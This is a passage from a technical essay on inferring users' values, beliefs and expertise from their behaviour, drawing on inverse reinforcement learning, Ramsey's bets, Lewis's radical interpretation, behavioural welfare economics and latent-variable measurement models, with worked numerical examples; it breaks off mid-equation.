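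For Skalse and colleagues, an observer can tolerate ambiguity when every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same decision. This is a mathematical form of Marschak's principle. They also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out reward functions that the other allows. Within a single environment, most kinds of data they studied leave similar ambiguities, so an observer may well learn more from a second environment than from a second kind of data.

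Some second environments are more useful than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds that differ only in layout. A reward learned in the first carries over to the second, but one learned only in the second can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the algorithm choose the environments and gives guarantees on how many demonstrations it needs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that predictions can carry over to new environments without fully identifying the reward function, provided the environments already observed differ enough in what actions lead to.

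All of this assumes that the planner is known. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) relax this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* by learning from several people who each behave suboptimally. Each person's behaviour is consistent with a set of reward functions, and the overlap of these sets can shrink but not grow as more people are added. But someone has to specify how far each person's behaviour is from optimal, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the observer cannot infer this from behaviour alone.

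### A user who misperceives outcomes

The users discussed so far have correctly perceived what happened to them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who may misperceive outcomes. The user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates, such as two ways of getting an assistant to fix a bug. Before each choice, the user draws a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. This rule, called Thompson sampling, makes people try uncertain options now and then. The user then correctly updates their beliefs on the outcome as they perceive it. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes or the user's perceptions of them.

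In the simpler of two versions, the bias is fixed. The user perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v, whatever they believed beforehand. An option with a true success rate of μ then appears to succeed at the rate

uμ + v(1 − μ).

Say that two options truly succeed 80% and 50% of the time, and that u = 0.9 and v = 0.3.

| | First option | Second option |
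|---|---|---|
| True success rate, μ | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Successes perceived as successes, uμ | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Failures perceived as successes, v(1 − μ) | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Perceived success rate | 0.78 | 0.60 |

A second user is accurate, and lives in a world where the options really do succeed 78% and 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the two users produce every sequence of choices with the same probability, provided that they start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. Their first choices have the same probabilities because their beliefs are the same. For either option, both users have the same chance of perceiving a success, so their beliefs after the first round have the same distribution, and the argument repeats for every later round. An observer who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely will therefore still think so after any number of choices.

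The mistake matters to anyone who relies on the user's choices. The misperceiving user sees a gap of 18 percentage points between the options when the true gap is 30, and will typically take longer to settle on the better one. An observer who trusts the user's perception would conclude that the options are closer than they are. With more extreme values, such as u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the options appear to succeed 40% and 55% of the time, and the user comes to prefer the worse one.

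Biechy and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated users. Statistical classifiers given up to 800 choices per user were 50% accurate at distinguishing biased users from their accurate counterparts, the same as guessing. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, did no better with up to 400 choices per user. These simulations confirm the mathematics, but they are not evidence that real people have a fixed bias of this kind.

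### What forced failures can reveal

The second version resembles confirmation bias. The more confident a user is in an option, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. This bias can reinforce itself. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain starting beliefs, such a user has a nonzero chance of choosing an inferior option forever. In one simulation with four options, 1,824 of 4,000 biased users became stuck on an option that succeeded half the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by not choosing the best option.

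Because a biased user's belief resists contrary evidence, an observer can detect the bias by making an option the user already trusts fail several times in a row, then checking whether the user chooses it again. Suppose the user's belief is equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, an expected success rate of 83%. After 16 forced failures, the estimate of a user who perceives them accurately falls to 5/22, or 23%. A strongly biased user who perceives all 16 as successes raises their estimate to 21/22, or 95%.

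Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can reach any required accuracy in a finite number of failures, if the user's initial confidence is high enough for the strength of the bias. In one simulated case, their formula guaranteed success within 260 rounds, but about 16 were enough to classify 95% of users correctly. A gentler version lets users choose freely and makes the option fail only when they pick it. This version needed 27 rounds to reach the same accuracy, but the average unbiased user experienced 9.6 failures, compared with 16.1 in the original test. When the guaranteed protection of the user's confidence was much weaker, the gentler version did not reach 95% accuracy within 600 rounds.

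The test can fail completely when the bias is fixed. If v = 0, the biased user perceives every forced failure as a failure, just as the accurate user does, so the two remain indistinguishable. In the example with v = 0.3, the biased user perceives about 30% of forced failures as successes and the accurate user perceives none, so the two are no longer exactly equivalent. Biechy and colleagues do not say how much their choices would differ, and the difference may well be small. If the failures continue, the biased user's estimate of the success rate approaches 30% and the accurate user's approaches zero. Both are below the other option's perceived rate of 60%, so both users would eventually switch, differing mainly in how soon.

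It is still unknown which interventions can identify a fixed bias with v above zero. It is also unknown whether passive observation could identify the belief-dependent bias, since the equivalence proof covers only the fixed kind.

The study has no human data. The closest it came to a test outside the simulated bandits was using Qwen3-4B in place of a person. When the prompt described an option's successful history, Qwen3-4B reported up to 35% of that option's failures as successes. As an observer that could see the interventions, it classified only 68% of users correctly under forced choices, although its confidence scores separated the two groups much better. Real users may also get tired, change their goals or suspect a trick, which the study's model does not account for.

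Biechy and colleagues say developers should not simply run the test on customers. Even 16 consecutive failures would frustrate people and damage their trust, and a user who keeps believing in an option may be right about it. They want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes, and would restrict evaluations to low-stakes settings where users have consented and can verify the evidence against their beliefs. Consent could affect the result, because a user who knows that some failures are staged has good reason to discount them and may then look biased to the observer.

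### Added knowledge and other data

None of these proofs shows that a user's values or biases are unknowable. Each one concerns a particular set of candidate explanations and a particular kind of data, and changing either can change the answer. Biechy and colleagues' observer, for instance, does not know the options' true success rates. A developer who has measured them as 0.8 and 0.5, and who can estimate the perceived rates of 0.78 and 0.60 from the choices of many users with the same bias, has two equations,

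0.8u + 0.2v = 0.78 and 0.5u + 0.5v = 0.60,

whose only solution is u = 0.9 and v = 0.3. Without the measured rates, even a large population may not help. Biechy and colleagues note that biased users can look like unbiased ones as a group too, if the observer puts no restriction on the environments they might be in.

Two explanations can also fit the behaviour equally well without being equally plausible. The choices don't change the odds between the misperceiving user and the accurate one, so an observer with good independent grounds for odds of nine to one can keep them.

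Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can distinguish between explanations that fit their choices equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine reading the program that Alice runs when she plays poker. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is low. An observer could tell from the program what Alice wants, provided that the variable the programmer labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. If Alice were human, the observer would have to establish that the corresponding process in her brain represents it.

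## Choosing the assumptions that separate values from mistakes

A developer cannot read a user's reasoning the way an observer could read Alice's poker program, so the developer must assume something about how values lead to behaviour. Some assumptions are very general, such as that people are consistent, and others concern a single bias. Different assumptions can lead to very different conclusions about the user's values from the same record of behaviour.

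### Ramsey's bets

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to measure a person's beliefs and desires together, from their choices between bets. He assumed that people choose whatever has the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by how strongly the person believes it will happen. The method starts from an *ethically neutral* proposition, Ramsey's term for one that the person does not care about for its own sake. For most people, "this coin will land heads" is an example.

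Suppose that someone prefers outcome X to outcome Y. They can have X on heads and Y on tails, or the reverse. If they find the two bets equally good, they must believe in heads to degree 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give the algebra, with b for the belief and u for the value of an outcome:

b × u(X) + (1 − b) × u(Y) = b × u(Y) + (1 − b) × u(X).

This simplifies to (2b − 1) × (u(X) − u(Y)) = 0, and since X and Y differ in value, b must be 1/2. The simplification requires neutrality, because someone who enjoyed seeing heads would value X on heads more than X on tails, so the terms would not cancel.

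The coin can then measure values. An outcome that is exactly as good as a toss between X and Y lies halfway between them, and further tosses divide the scale as finely as one likes. Once the values are known, so is the belief in any other proposition q. One finds the sure outcome Z that is as good as having X if q is true and Y if it is false, and the belief is

(u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y)).

Ramsey's method would distinguish users A and B of the accept-or-check example, whose choices fixed only the product pL = 1. The developer asks each of them for the largest sure loss they would accept to avoid a coin toss that lets an error through on heads. A would accept 25 and B 2.5, so their losses from an error are twice those amounts, 50 and 5. Both would accept a sure loss of up to 1 to avoid accepting an answer unchecked, so A believes the chance of error is 2% and B believes it is 20%. The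 notice about the error rate also distinguished them, but only if they believed it, whereas Ramsey's first step tests whether the user treats the coin as fair.

The method assumes that the person is coherent. Suppose A believes that 2% of answers are wrong but gives small chances too much weight, and decides as if the figure were 6%. A would then take a loss of up to 3 rather than accept an answer unchecked, and the developer would record a belief of 6%. Because the method does not allow for mistakes in choosing, it treats this one as a belief. If A's answers to different bets contradicted each other, the developer would know that the assumption had failed, but not which answers to keep. Ramsey did not claim much precision. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) quotes his remark that completing the theory would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid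 to two".

### Interpreting a person as reasonable

Ramsey's method also requires a person who understands the bets. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, the philosopher Donald Davidson set it aside for this reason, since he wanted to explain how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker in the first place. The interpreter can't tell what a user means by calling an answer "reliable" without knowing how likely she thinks it is to be right, and can't learn that from her words without knowing what she means by them. Davidson's solution, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and works out what her words must then mean.

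In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) asked more broadly what determines the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl, given every physical fact about him, including his movements and all the evidence that has ever reached him. Lewis proposed six constraints, of which two matter most here. The Rationalization Principle requires that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl give him good reasons for his actions, which Lewis took to mean that the actions maximise expected value. The Principle of Charity requires that we attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have.

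Lewis preferred a version of charity that assumes Karl shares our basic values and our way of learning from evidence, rather than a crude version that assumes he simply agrees with us. This way of learning must produce roughly our beliefs from our evidence and roughly Karl's beliefs from his. The shared values produce different desires when combined with different beliefs. Under this version, we can attribute errors to Karl as long as we would have made them in his place.

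The two versions can give quite different results for a user model. The crude version assumes that users know the assistant's true error rate, an assumption that gave a loss of 10 for user A. The better version starts from the evidence A has. If A noticed only 2 errors in 100 answers, a reasonable person in A's position would estimate the error rate at about 2%, which makes the loss 50. The assistant's logs contain some of this evidence, but not what A has heard from colleagues.

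Charity also rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner, since a user who wants errors and always fails to get them is hardly reasonable. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) adds that an interpretation should fit Karl's kind and not only Karl. Lewis compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores a particular number. A defective calculator in that state still stores the number, even though the state no longer plays its usual role. Similarly, a user might want accurate work even though her behaviour doesn't show it. This is a reason to estimate from many people how wants lead to actions and apply that estimate to one user, but it will mislead when that user is an exception.

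What counts as reasonable depends on who is judging. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three charitable interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would interpret the same person differently. They also argue that interpretation based on any existing version of decision theory, which seems to offer a less personal standard, has one of three faults: it allows several interpretations, it does not apply to ordinary people, or it needs information that the interpreter cannot have. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* defends Lewis and attributes several common objections to misunderstandings of his theory. The dispute is about whether physical facts alone determine what people think. A developer can ask users questions, so missing information is less of a problem, but users still violate decision theory's axioms and several interpretations may still fit.

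### Assuming a bias or learning it

A narrower assumption is that users are reasonable except for one bias of known strength. Say that experiments on similar people show that they know the assistant's error rate but act as if it were half as high. User A's switch at a checking cost of 1 then implies a loss of 20. The same behaviour has now produced three estimates:

| Assumption about user A | Error rate A acts on | Loss inferred |
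|---|---|---|
| Knows the true rate | 10% | 10 |
| Believes what A's own experience supports | 2% | 50 |
| Knows the true rate but halves it when deciding | 5% | 20 |

The developer has to estimate the strength of the bias from data in which the users' values are already known. For instance, the developer could run a task in which users lose points for checking an answer, lose 20 points for an error, and know that 10% of answers are wrong. Unbiased users who care only about points would stop checking when the deduction for it reaches 2 points. If they stop at 1, they are treating the risk as half its actual size, and the developer can apply that factor to tasks with unknown stakes. This assumes that the bias is equally strong in both kinds of task, which is doubtful if people treat their own contracts more carefully than an experimenter's points.

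In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a person's whole planner from data instead of specifying a bias in advance. They used a differentiable planner, which a program can adjust in small steps until it fits the person's behaviour. It could infer rewards better than a method that assumed the wrong bias. But an adjustable planner only approximates exact planning, and the approximation reduced accuracy far more than the learning improved it. They recommended combining learning from data with what is known about human biases. Better approximations would reduce the loss, but some assumption beyond the behaviour itself would still be necessary.

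*Human irrationality*, published in 2021, showed that a known bias can even help an observer infer what a person values. In its example, a person can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the choice doesn't reveal which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer the preference.

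### Leaving out misleading choices

Economists who judge policies by how well off they leave people need an account of what people want, even when their choices are inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to provide one without modelling the mind. Roughly, they count x as unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. This criterion never overrules a choice, and no other criterion with that property ranks more options.

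Under weak assumptions, the ranking also contains no cycles. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. A person would then never pick y when x was available, z when y was available, or x when z was available, so they could not pick any of the three when offered all of them. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim says the criterion has the advantage of needing no potentially unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives.

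However, the criterion often gives no ranking. At a checking cost of 2, user A accepted answers before the notice and checked them afterwards, so A chose neither option unambiguously. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow refinements, which discard choices made under conditions that independent evidence shows to be misleading. The developer has such evidence, because the measured error rate was 10% and users had no way of knowing it. Without the choices made before the notice, checking ranks above accepting for A, and accepting still ranks above checking for B. Both rankings match what the users actually stood to lose.

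Evidence that a choice was a mistake has to concern the conditions of the choice, for example that a display hid one of the options. A developer who discarded choices because they looked unwise would substitute their own values for the user's. Many conditions are hard to classify. Someone who reads long answers in the morning and short ones at night may be too tired at night to choose well, or may sensibly want less to read.

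### Preferences that depend on the question

These methods all assume there is a preference to find. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, report three experiments in which people chose between two bets and later priced each bet separately. One bet had a better chance of winning and the other had a larger prize. People who chose the likelier bet often put a higher price on the other one. Someone might choose a 90% chance of 10 over a 20% chance of 45, then price the first bet at 8 and the second at 11. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who name a price start from the prize and adjust downwards, so a large prize raises the price.

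This is a problem for Ramsey's method, because finding a sure outcome as good as a bet is much like pricing the bet. A developer could measure different values in the same users depending on whether it asked them to choose or to name prices. Such results led to the view that people often construct their preferences as they answer, which Slovic describes in *The construction of preference*. Simon and colleagues (2008) found signs that people form these preferences for the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people also construct preferences through their interactions with AI systems, so a snapshot of those preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

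The experiments are consistent with people having some lasting preferences. Nearly everyone would prefer a 90% chance of 10 to a 20% chance of 10, whether asked to choose or to name a price. A lawyer who would lose her job over a misread contract probably worried about misreading contracts before a survey asked her about it. The reversals are also systematic, so it is possible to correct for them. If independent evidence shows that the prices people name depend too much on the size of the prize, then under Bernheim and Rangel's rule we would discard the prices and keep the choices. But people may also give too much weight to the chance of winning when they choose, in which case neither answer should be the standard.

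### The inner rational agent

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to preference purification, which treats departures from rational choice theory as errors and reconstructs the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach implicitly divides a person into an inner rational agent and an outer psychological shell that traps it.

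A user might pick whichever of two answers comes first, whether it is the short one or the long one. An analyst might want to remove the effect of order and find out which she really prefers. But correct reasoning does not determine whether someone should like short answers, so a version of her that reasoned perfectly might have no preference between them. Thoma (2020) describes this critique, which Sugden developed further in a book, as a powerful objection to the common core of many recent attempts to measure the welfare of people whose choices are inconsistent.

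*The econ within or the econ above* replies that purification needs only structural rationality, which concerns whether someone's attitudes fit together, and not procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. On this account, an analyst can look for preferences that fit together without supposing that an agent inside the person already holds them. This seems to answer the complaint about psychology, but there may be several ways to make a person's preferences fit. For example, the bettor could lower the price from 11 to 7 or choose the other bet.

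*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two axioms. Some economists require the preferences that count for welfare to be independent of context, while others give priority to consumer sovereignty, which roughly means respecting people's own choices. It is hard to do both when choices change with context. Bernheim and Rangel's basic criterion uses only the choices and needs no inner agent, but it comes closer to purification each time an analyst discards the choices made under some condition. Discarding choices that were based on a false error rate is relatively safe because the developer can measure the true rate, but no similar measurement can determine which of two answers should come first.

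### When there may be no single fact

User A's loss was an unknown fact that a coin toss or a notice would have revealed. But when a bettor chooses one bet and puts a higher price on the other, an observer could know all of the bettor's answers and still not find a single ranking of the two bets, perhaps because none exists.

Lewis allowed in 1974 that sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the constraints, and several compromises do about equally well. He suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. He would not accept that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy every constraint perfectly, and said that a proof of this would only show that some constraint was missing. In the postscripts he concluded that when interpretations tie for best, a person's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that these interpretations conflict. One option he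 gave was to attribute only the attitudes common to all of them. For the bettor, that might include preferring either bet to a 20% chance of 10, and preferring a sure 12 to either bet.

More evidence of the right kind can narrow down a person's preference if the person has a stable one. Otherwise, further questions only produce more answers that depend on how the developer asked, and their average describes nobody's preference. The two cases are hard to tell apart because measuring a stable preference with a biased question also produces conflicting answers. A developer could use one set of bets to estimate the bias in the prices a person gives, correct for it, and check whether the corrected prices agree with the person's choices among new bets. Agreement would suggest a stable preference. Without it, storing a range is safer, along with the question that produced each end.

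### Reasons and roles

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic. For an assistant with one user, it mainly argues against the view that the assistant should satisfy that user's preferences as fully as possible. The paper proposes looking at the reasons and values behind preferences, and holding AI systems to norms that suit their social role and that the people affected could agree on.

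Knowing the reason for a user's choice can help an assistant predict what she will want in other situations, even when the choice alone would not. If a lawyer says she wants a short summary because her client is calling in ten minutes, the assistant has no grounds to shorten tomorrow's summary. Norms can also make some inferences unnecessary. A good paralegal would tell her which clauses a summary left out without first estimating how much she cares about the memo, and an assistant could do the same.

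Still, a norm applies equally to all users, even when their stakes differ. A norm of checking every answer would leave user B worse off, so whoever sets the norm needs at least a rough idea of how much users stand to lose.

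## Combining several imperfect measures

A developer who wants to know how much a user understands or stands to lose seldom has one good measure, but may have several poor ones. For example, a skills test, a self-rating and a record of how often she asks for help are all proxies for her expertise. How these proxies vary together can show how good each one is, even though nobody observes her expertise directly. This requires a *measurement model*, which specifies how each proxy depends on the latent state (here, expertise) and on error.

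### One proxy

Say that users catch one more of an assistant's errors per week for each extra unit of expertise, θ. The developer has only a test score, x = θ + e, where the error e is unrelated to everything else. If θ and e both have a variance of 1, half the variation in scores is error, and users catch only half an error more for each extra point. In general, the true slope shrinks by the factor

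var(θ) / (var(θ) + var(e)).

Statisticians call this *attenuation*. Testing more users does not remove it, because the estimate would simply settle at 0.5.

Attenuation also distorts the estimated effects of other variables. Suppose the developer measures trust perfectly, and that trust has a 0.5 correlation with expertise but does not itself affect how many errors users catch. A regression of errors caught on test scores and trust gives a coefficient of 0.43 for the score and 0.29 for trust. The score is too noisy to account for all of the effect of expertise, and part of the remainder appears as an effect of trust. A developer who believed this result might try to help users catch errors by raising their trust, which would not work.

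The correction is easy if the developer knows var(e), the variance of the error, but they can't estimate it from a single proxy. If a score has a variance of 2, expertise and error could each contribute 1, or either could account for almost all of it.

### Three proxies

The simplest measurement model for several proxies is the *factor model*. We standardise expertise and every proxy to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and write each proxy as

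xⱼ = λⱼθ + eⱼ.

The *loading* λⱼ is the proxy's correlation with expertise. We also assume *conditional independence*, meaning that the proxies are unrelated among people with the same θ. The correlation between any two proxies is then the product of their loadings. With two proxies, we have one product and two unknown loadings, the same problem as with p and L in the accept-or-check example. Adding a third proxy gives us three products for three unknown loadings.

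Suppose the correlations are 0.42 between a test and a self-rating, 0.35 between the test and help-seeking, and 0.30 between the self-rating and help-seeking. (Help-seeking is scored so that a higher number means asking less often.) For the test,

λ² = (0.42 × 0.35) / 0.30 = 0.49,

so its loading is 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the self-rating and 0.5 for help-seeking. Loadings of −0.7, −0.6 and −0.5 would fit equally well, but θ would then stand for a lack of expertise. Assuming that experts do better on the test settles the sign.

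Suppose that people who overrate themselves also see little need to ask for help. This shared error raises the correlation between the self-rating and help-seeking to 0.40, although the true loadings are still 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5.

| | True loading | Loading calculated after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Self-rating | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Help-seeking | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The new loadings still reproduce all three correlations exactly, but they make the self-rating look like the best measure, even though the test is better. A user might score one standard deviation below average on the test and one above average on the other two measures. The best linear estimate of her expertise from the true loadings, allowing for the shared error, is 0.01 standard deviations above average. The estimate from the calculated loadings is 0.41. An assistant relying on the calculated loadings would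 be more likely to leave out explanations for people who overrate themselves.

A fourth proxy, here a colleague's rating with a true loading of 0.8, makes the model testable. Four proxies can be divided into two pairs in three ways. If all the errors are independent, multiplying the correlations within the two pairs gives 0.168 each time. With the shared error, the division that pairs self-rating with help-seeking gives 0.224, while the other two still give 0.168.

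The developer then knows that something is wrong but can't tell what. The self-rating and help-seeking may share an error, or the test and the colleague's rating may, in which case the loadings of 0.61, 0.69 and 0.58 are right and the colleague's rating has a loading of 0.69. Both explanations fit all six correlations exactly. If confidence affected all four proxies in the same proportions as expertise does, comparing the three products wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would agree even though θ would be a mixture of expertise and confidence.

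### Several components

A model with several components has a further ambiguity, called *rotation*. The table gives two sets of loadings for the same three proxies. On the left, the components are expertise and trust, which we assume are uncorrelated for now. On the right, they are two mixtures of these, F = 0.8 × expertise + 0.6 × trust and G = 0.8 × trust − 0.6 × expertise.

| Proxy | Expertise | Trust | F | G |
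|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills test | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Answers accepted unchecked | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Question about trust | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Both sets imply correlations of 0.25 between unchecked acceptance and each of the other proxies, and zero between the test and the trust question. Adding more proxies would not help if each could depend on both components, because their loadings would rotate too. However, Freyberger (2021), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, credits Williams with showing that the division of each proxy's variance between the latent variables and error does not depend on such choices. Here, the two components together account for half the variation in unchecked acceptance under either set.

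To select the left-hand description, the developer must assume that some loadings are zero. If expertise and trust are uncorrelated, the developer need only assume that trust does not affect the test. If they may be correlated, as is likely, the developer must also assume that expertise does not affect the answer to the trust question. In general, each component needs a proxy that the other components do not affect, and enough other proxies to separate it from error.

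These zeros have to come from knowledge of how the proxies work. A skills test meant to measure only expertise may also depend on values, because people who don't care about the result may skip the hard questions. The model's "expertise" component would then mix skill and effort.

### Types of user

The factor model assumes that expertise is a continuous quantity with straight-line effects. A developer might instead divide users into types, such as novices, practitioners and specialists, and let each type have its own probability of giving each answer. Kruskal's 1977 theorem gives conditions under which three such proxies are enough to identify this model. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) extends the theorem to larger sets of proxies.

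For each proxy, imagine a table with one row per type and one column per answer. Its *Kruskal rank* I is the largest number such that any I rows are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With r types and proxies that are independent within each type, the data determine the size of every type and all the answer probabilities if

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

Two types and three yes-or-no questions just satisfy this condition. Each question has rank 2 as long as the types answer it differently, and 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. With three types the sum must reach 8, but each yes-or-no question still has a rank of at most 2. Allman and colleagues solve this by treating several questions as one with more possible answers. They show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no questions are enough for r types, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so three or four types need five questions. The guarantee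 is *generic*, meaning it can fail only for a vanishingly small share of the possible combinations of probabilities.

Counting unknowns is not a reliable substitute for checking the condition. Allman and colleagues cite Goodman's finding that the unknowns are not identified with three types and four yes-or-no questions, even though there are 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies in the data. Two proxies do not identify the types, no matter how many answers each allows.

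The theorem identifies the types only up to their labels. The data can show that one group makes up 30% of users and passes the test 90% of the time, but someone has to decide that these are the specialists. The theorem also assumes that the number of types is known.

### More general errors

Hu and Schennach (2008) dealt with continuous states and errors of almost any shape. Guo, Ghassami and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Estimation under Proxy-Based Full-Law Identification*, adapt their conditions. For one latent variable θ and three proxies, and leaving aside technical requirements, the conditions are:

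1. The proxies are independent given θ, so p(x₁, x₂, x₃ | θ) = p(x₁ | θ) p(x₂ | θ) p(x₃ | θ).
2. The first two proxies are *complete*. If a function g(θ) averages zero among people with the same x₁, for every value of x₁, then g must be zero everywhere, and likewise for x₂. Roughly, every difference in the distribution of θ shows up in the distribution of the proxy.
3. The third proxy distinguishes all values of θ, so p(x₃ | θ) and p(x₃ | θ′) differ whenever θ and θ′ do.
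4. Some known feature of the distributions, such as the average of one proxy given θ, equals θ. This fixes the labels and the unit.

Completeness excludes, for example, a test that is too easy. If everyone above a certain level gets full marks, the scores contain no information about differences above that level. Testing more users would not help, and neither would adding a second test with the same ceiling.

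Guo and colleagues also extend the result to several latent variables, each with three proxies. A model of expertise, trust and stakes would therefore need nine proxies. The latent variables must also be independent of each other given the other observed variables. That seems unlikely here, since someone who can spot an assistant's mistakes will probably trust it less than a colleague with the same job title who can't. The factor model allows correlated components but assumes linear effects.

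### Asking before and after the outcome

Hu (2021), in *Identification of causal models with unobservables*, proposes designing survey questions to meet conditions of this kind. In his main case, a person makes a choice X, an outcome Y follows, and both may depend on something unobserved, U. For an assistant's user, X could be whether she checks an answer, Y whether her memo turns out correct, and U her expertise. The survey has two questions:

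1. After the choice but before the outcome, the developer asks about the choice, for example why she made it. Call the answer Z.
2. After the outcome, the developer asks about the outcome, for example what impact she expects from it. Call the answer W.

Hu assumes that Z adds no information about the outcome Y once X and U are known, so p(Y | Z, X, U) = p(Y | X, U). Hu also assumes that W depends only on Y, U and independent error, so p(W | Y, X, Z, U) = p(W | Y, U).

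The developer then groups users by choice and outcome and tabulates W against Z within each group. Multiplying these tables and their inverses in the right order cancels the unknown effects of the first question and leaves a matrix that the developer can calculate from the data. When X and Y each have two values, each eigenvalue of this matrix is the odds ratio for one level of expertise, which is the factor by which checking multiplies the odds of a correct memo at that level. If the factor is 2 for novices and 6 for specialists, the method can distinguish the levels, and the eigenvectors give the probability of each answer to the second question at each level. If the factor is 3 for both, the method fails. Hu points out that the developer can detect such a failure from the data, provided that the independence assumptions hold.

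The method works badly for fixed characteristics such as age, which may affect every answer a person gives. In such cases, Hu suggests asking both questions before the outcome and using the outcome as the third proxy.

Hu's paper is theoretical, and real users could break its assumptions. Remembering a skipped check may change how a user answers the second question. Asking a user why she accepted an answer may also prompt her to check it. Two survey answers from one person can also share errors, such as those caused by a habit of agreeing. Hu recommends comparing the survey's estimate of the average effect of X with the result of a randomised experiment, which he still regards as the gold standard. A mismatch would count against the assumptions, but a match on the average would not prove that the estimates for novices and specialists are right.

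### Removing a hidden influence

Sometimes a developer only needs to keep a user's expertise from distorting another estimate, not to measure the expertise itself. In the regression above, trust seemed to help users catch errors because the test measured expertise poorly. A self-rating with independent error can correct this. The developer predicts each test score from the self-rating and trust, then uses the predicted score in place of the actual one. The test's error no longer biases the coefficients, because it is unrelated to both the self-rating and trust. The coefficients take their correct values of 1 for the predicted score and 0 for trust. If the measurement errors in the test and the self-rating had a correlation of 0.5, however, trust would still get a coefficient of 0.2.

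This is a simple case of proxy-based causal inference. Guo and colleagues place Kuroki and Pearl (2014) among those who recover the whole joint distribution, including the hidden variable, and Miao and co-authors (2018) among those who go straight to the effect. In the approach of Miao and co-authors, one proxy, z, must have no effect of its own on the outcome, and the action a must not affect the other proxy, w. The analyst looks for a function h such that

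E[Y | z, a] = Σ h(w, a) p(w | z, a),

where the sum is over the values of w. Averaging h(w, a) over all users then gives the expected outcome if everyone took action a. Finding h requires that the proxies carry enough information about the hidden variable, a condition similar to completeness.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, apply the idea to sequences of decisions. One of their examples is a medical record that omits the symptoms on which a doctor based a treatment. A tutor's records could mislead an assistant in the same way if the tutor explained more to students who looked lost, because explanations would then seem to go with worse results. The method corrects the expected reward of each action for the hidden influence. It does not recover the hidden context, and its model of what happens next still averages over the situations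 in which the original decision-maker acted.

### Choosing a unit

Expertise has no natural unit, so analysts choose one, often by setting a proxy's loading to 1. Freyberger counts such a restriction as a normalisation with respect to some quantity, and therefore harmless, if imposing it leaves the identified set of that quantity unchanged.

A course might raise a beginner's score from 20 to 30 and a specialist's from 60 to 80. The specialist gains twice as many points, but on a logarithmic scale the beginner gains more (0.41 against 0.29), because 30 is one and a half times 20, while 80 is only one and a third times 60. A developer who wants to teach whoever would learn most therefore gets opposite answers from two scales that rank users identically. If the aim is to save users time, the developer can avoid the problem by asking how many minutes the course would save each user.

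Freyberger studies this problem in models of how children's skills grow. Cunha, Heckman and Schennach's influential 2010 model sets the loading of one skill measure to 1 in every period. Freyberger points out that without a restriction like this, researchers cannot tell whether children are getting smarter or tests are getting easier. Agostinelli and Wiswall showed that when the equation for skill growth already fixes the unit of skill, treating a test as equally hard at every age can contradict the data.

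A simplified version of one popular growth equation shows how such a contradiction arises. In user terms, it could be

next skill = (a × skillˢ + b × practiceˢ)^(1/s),

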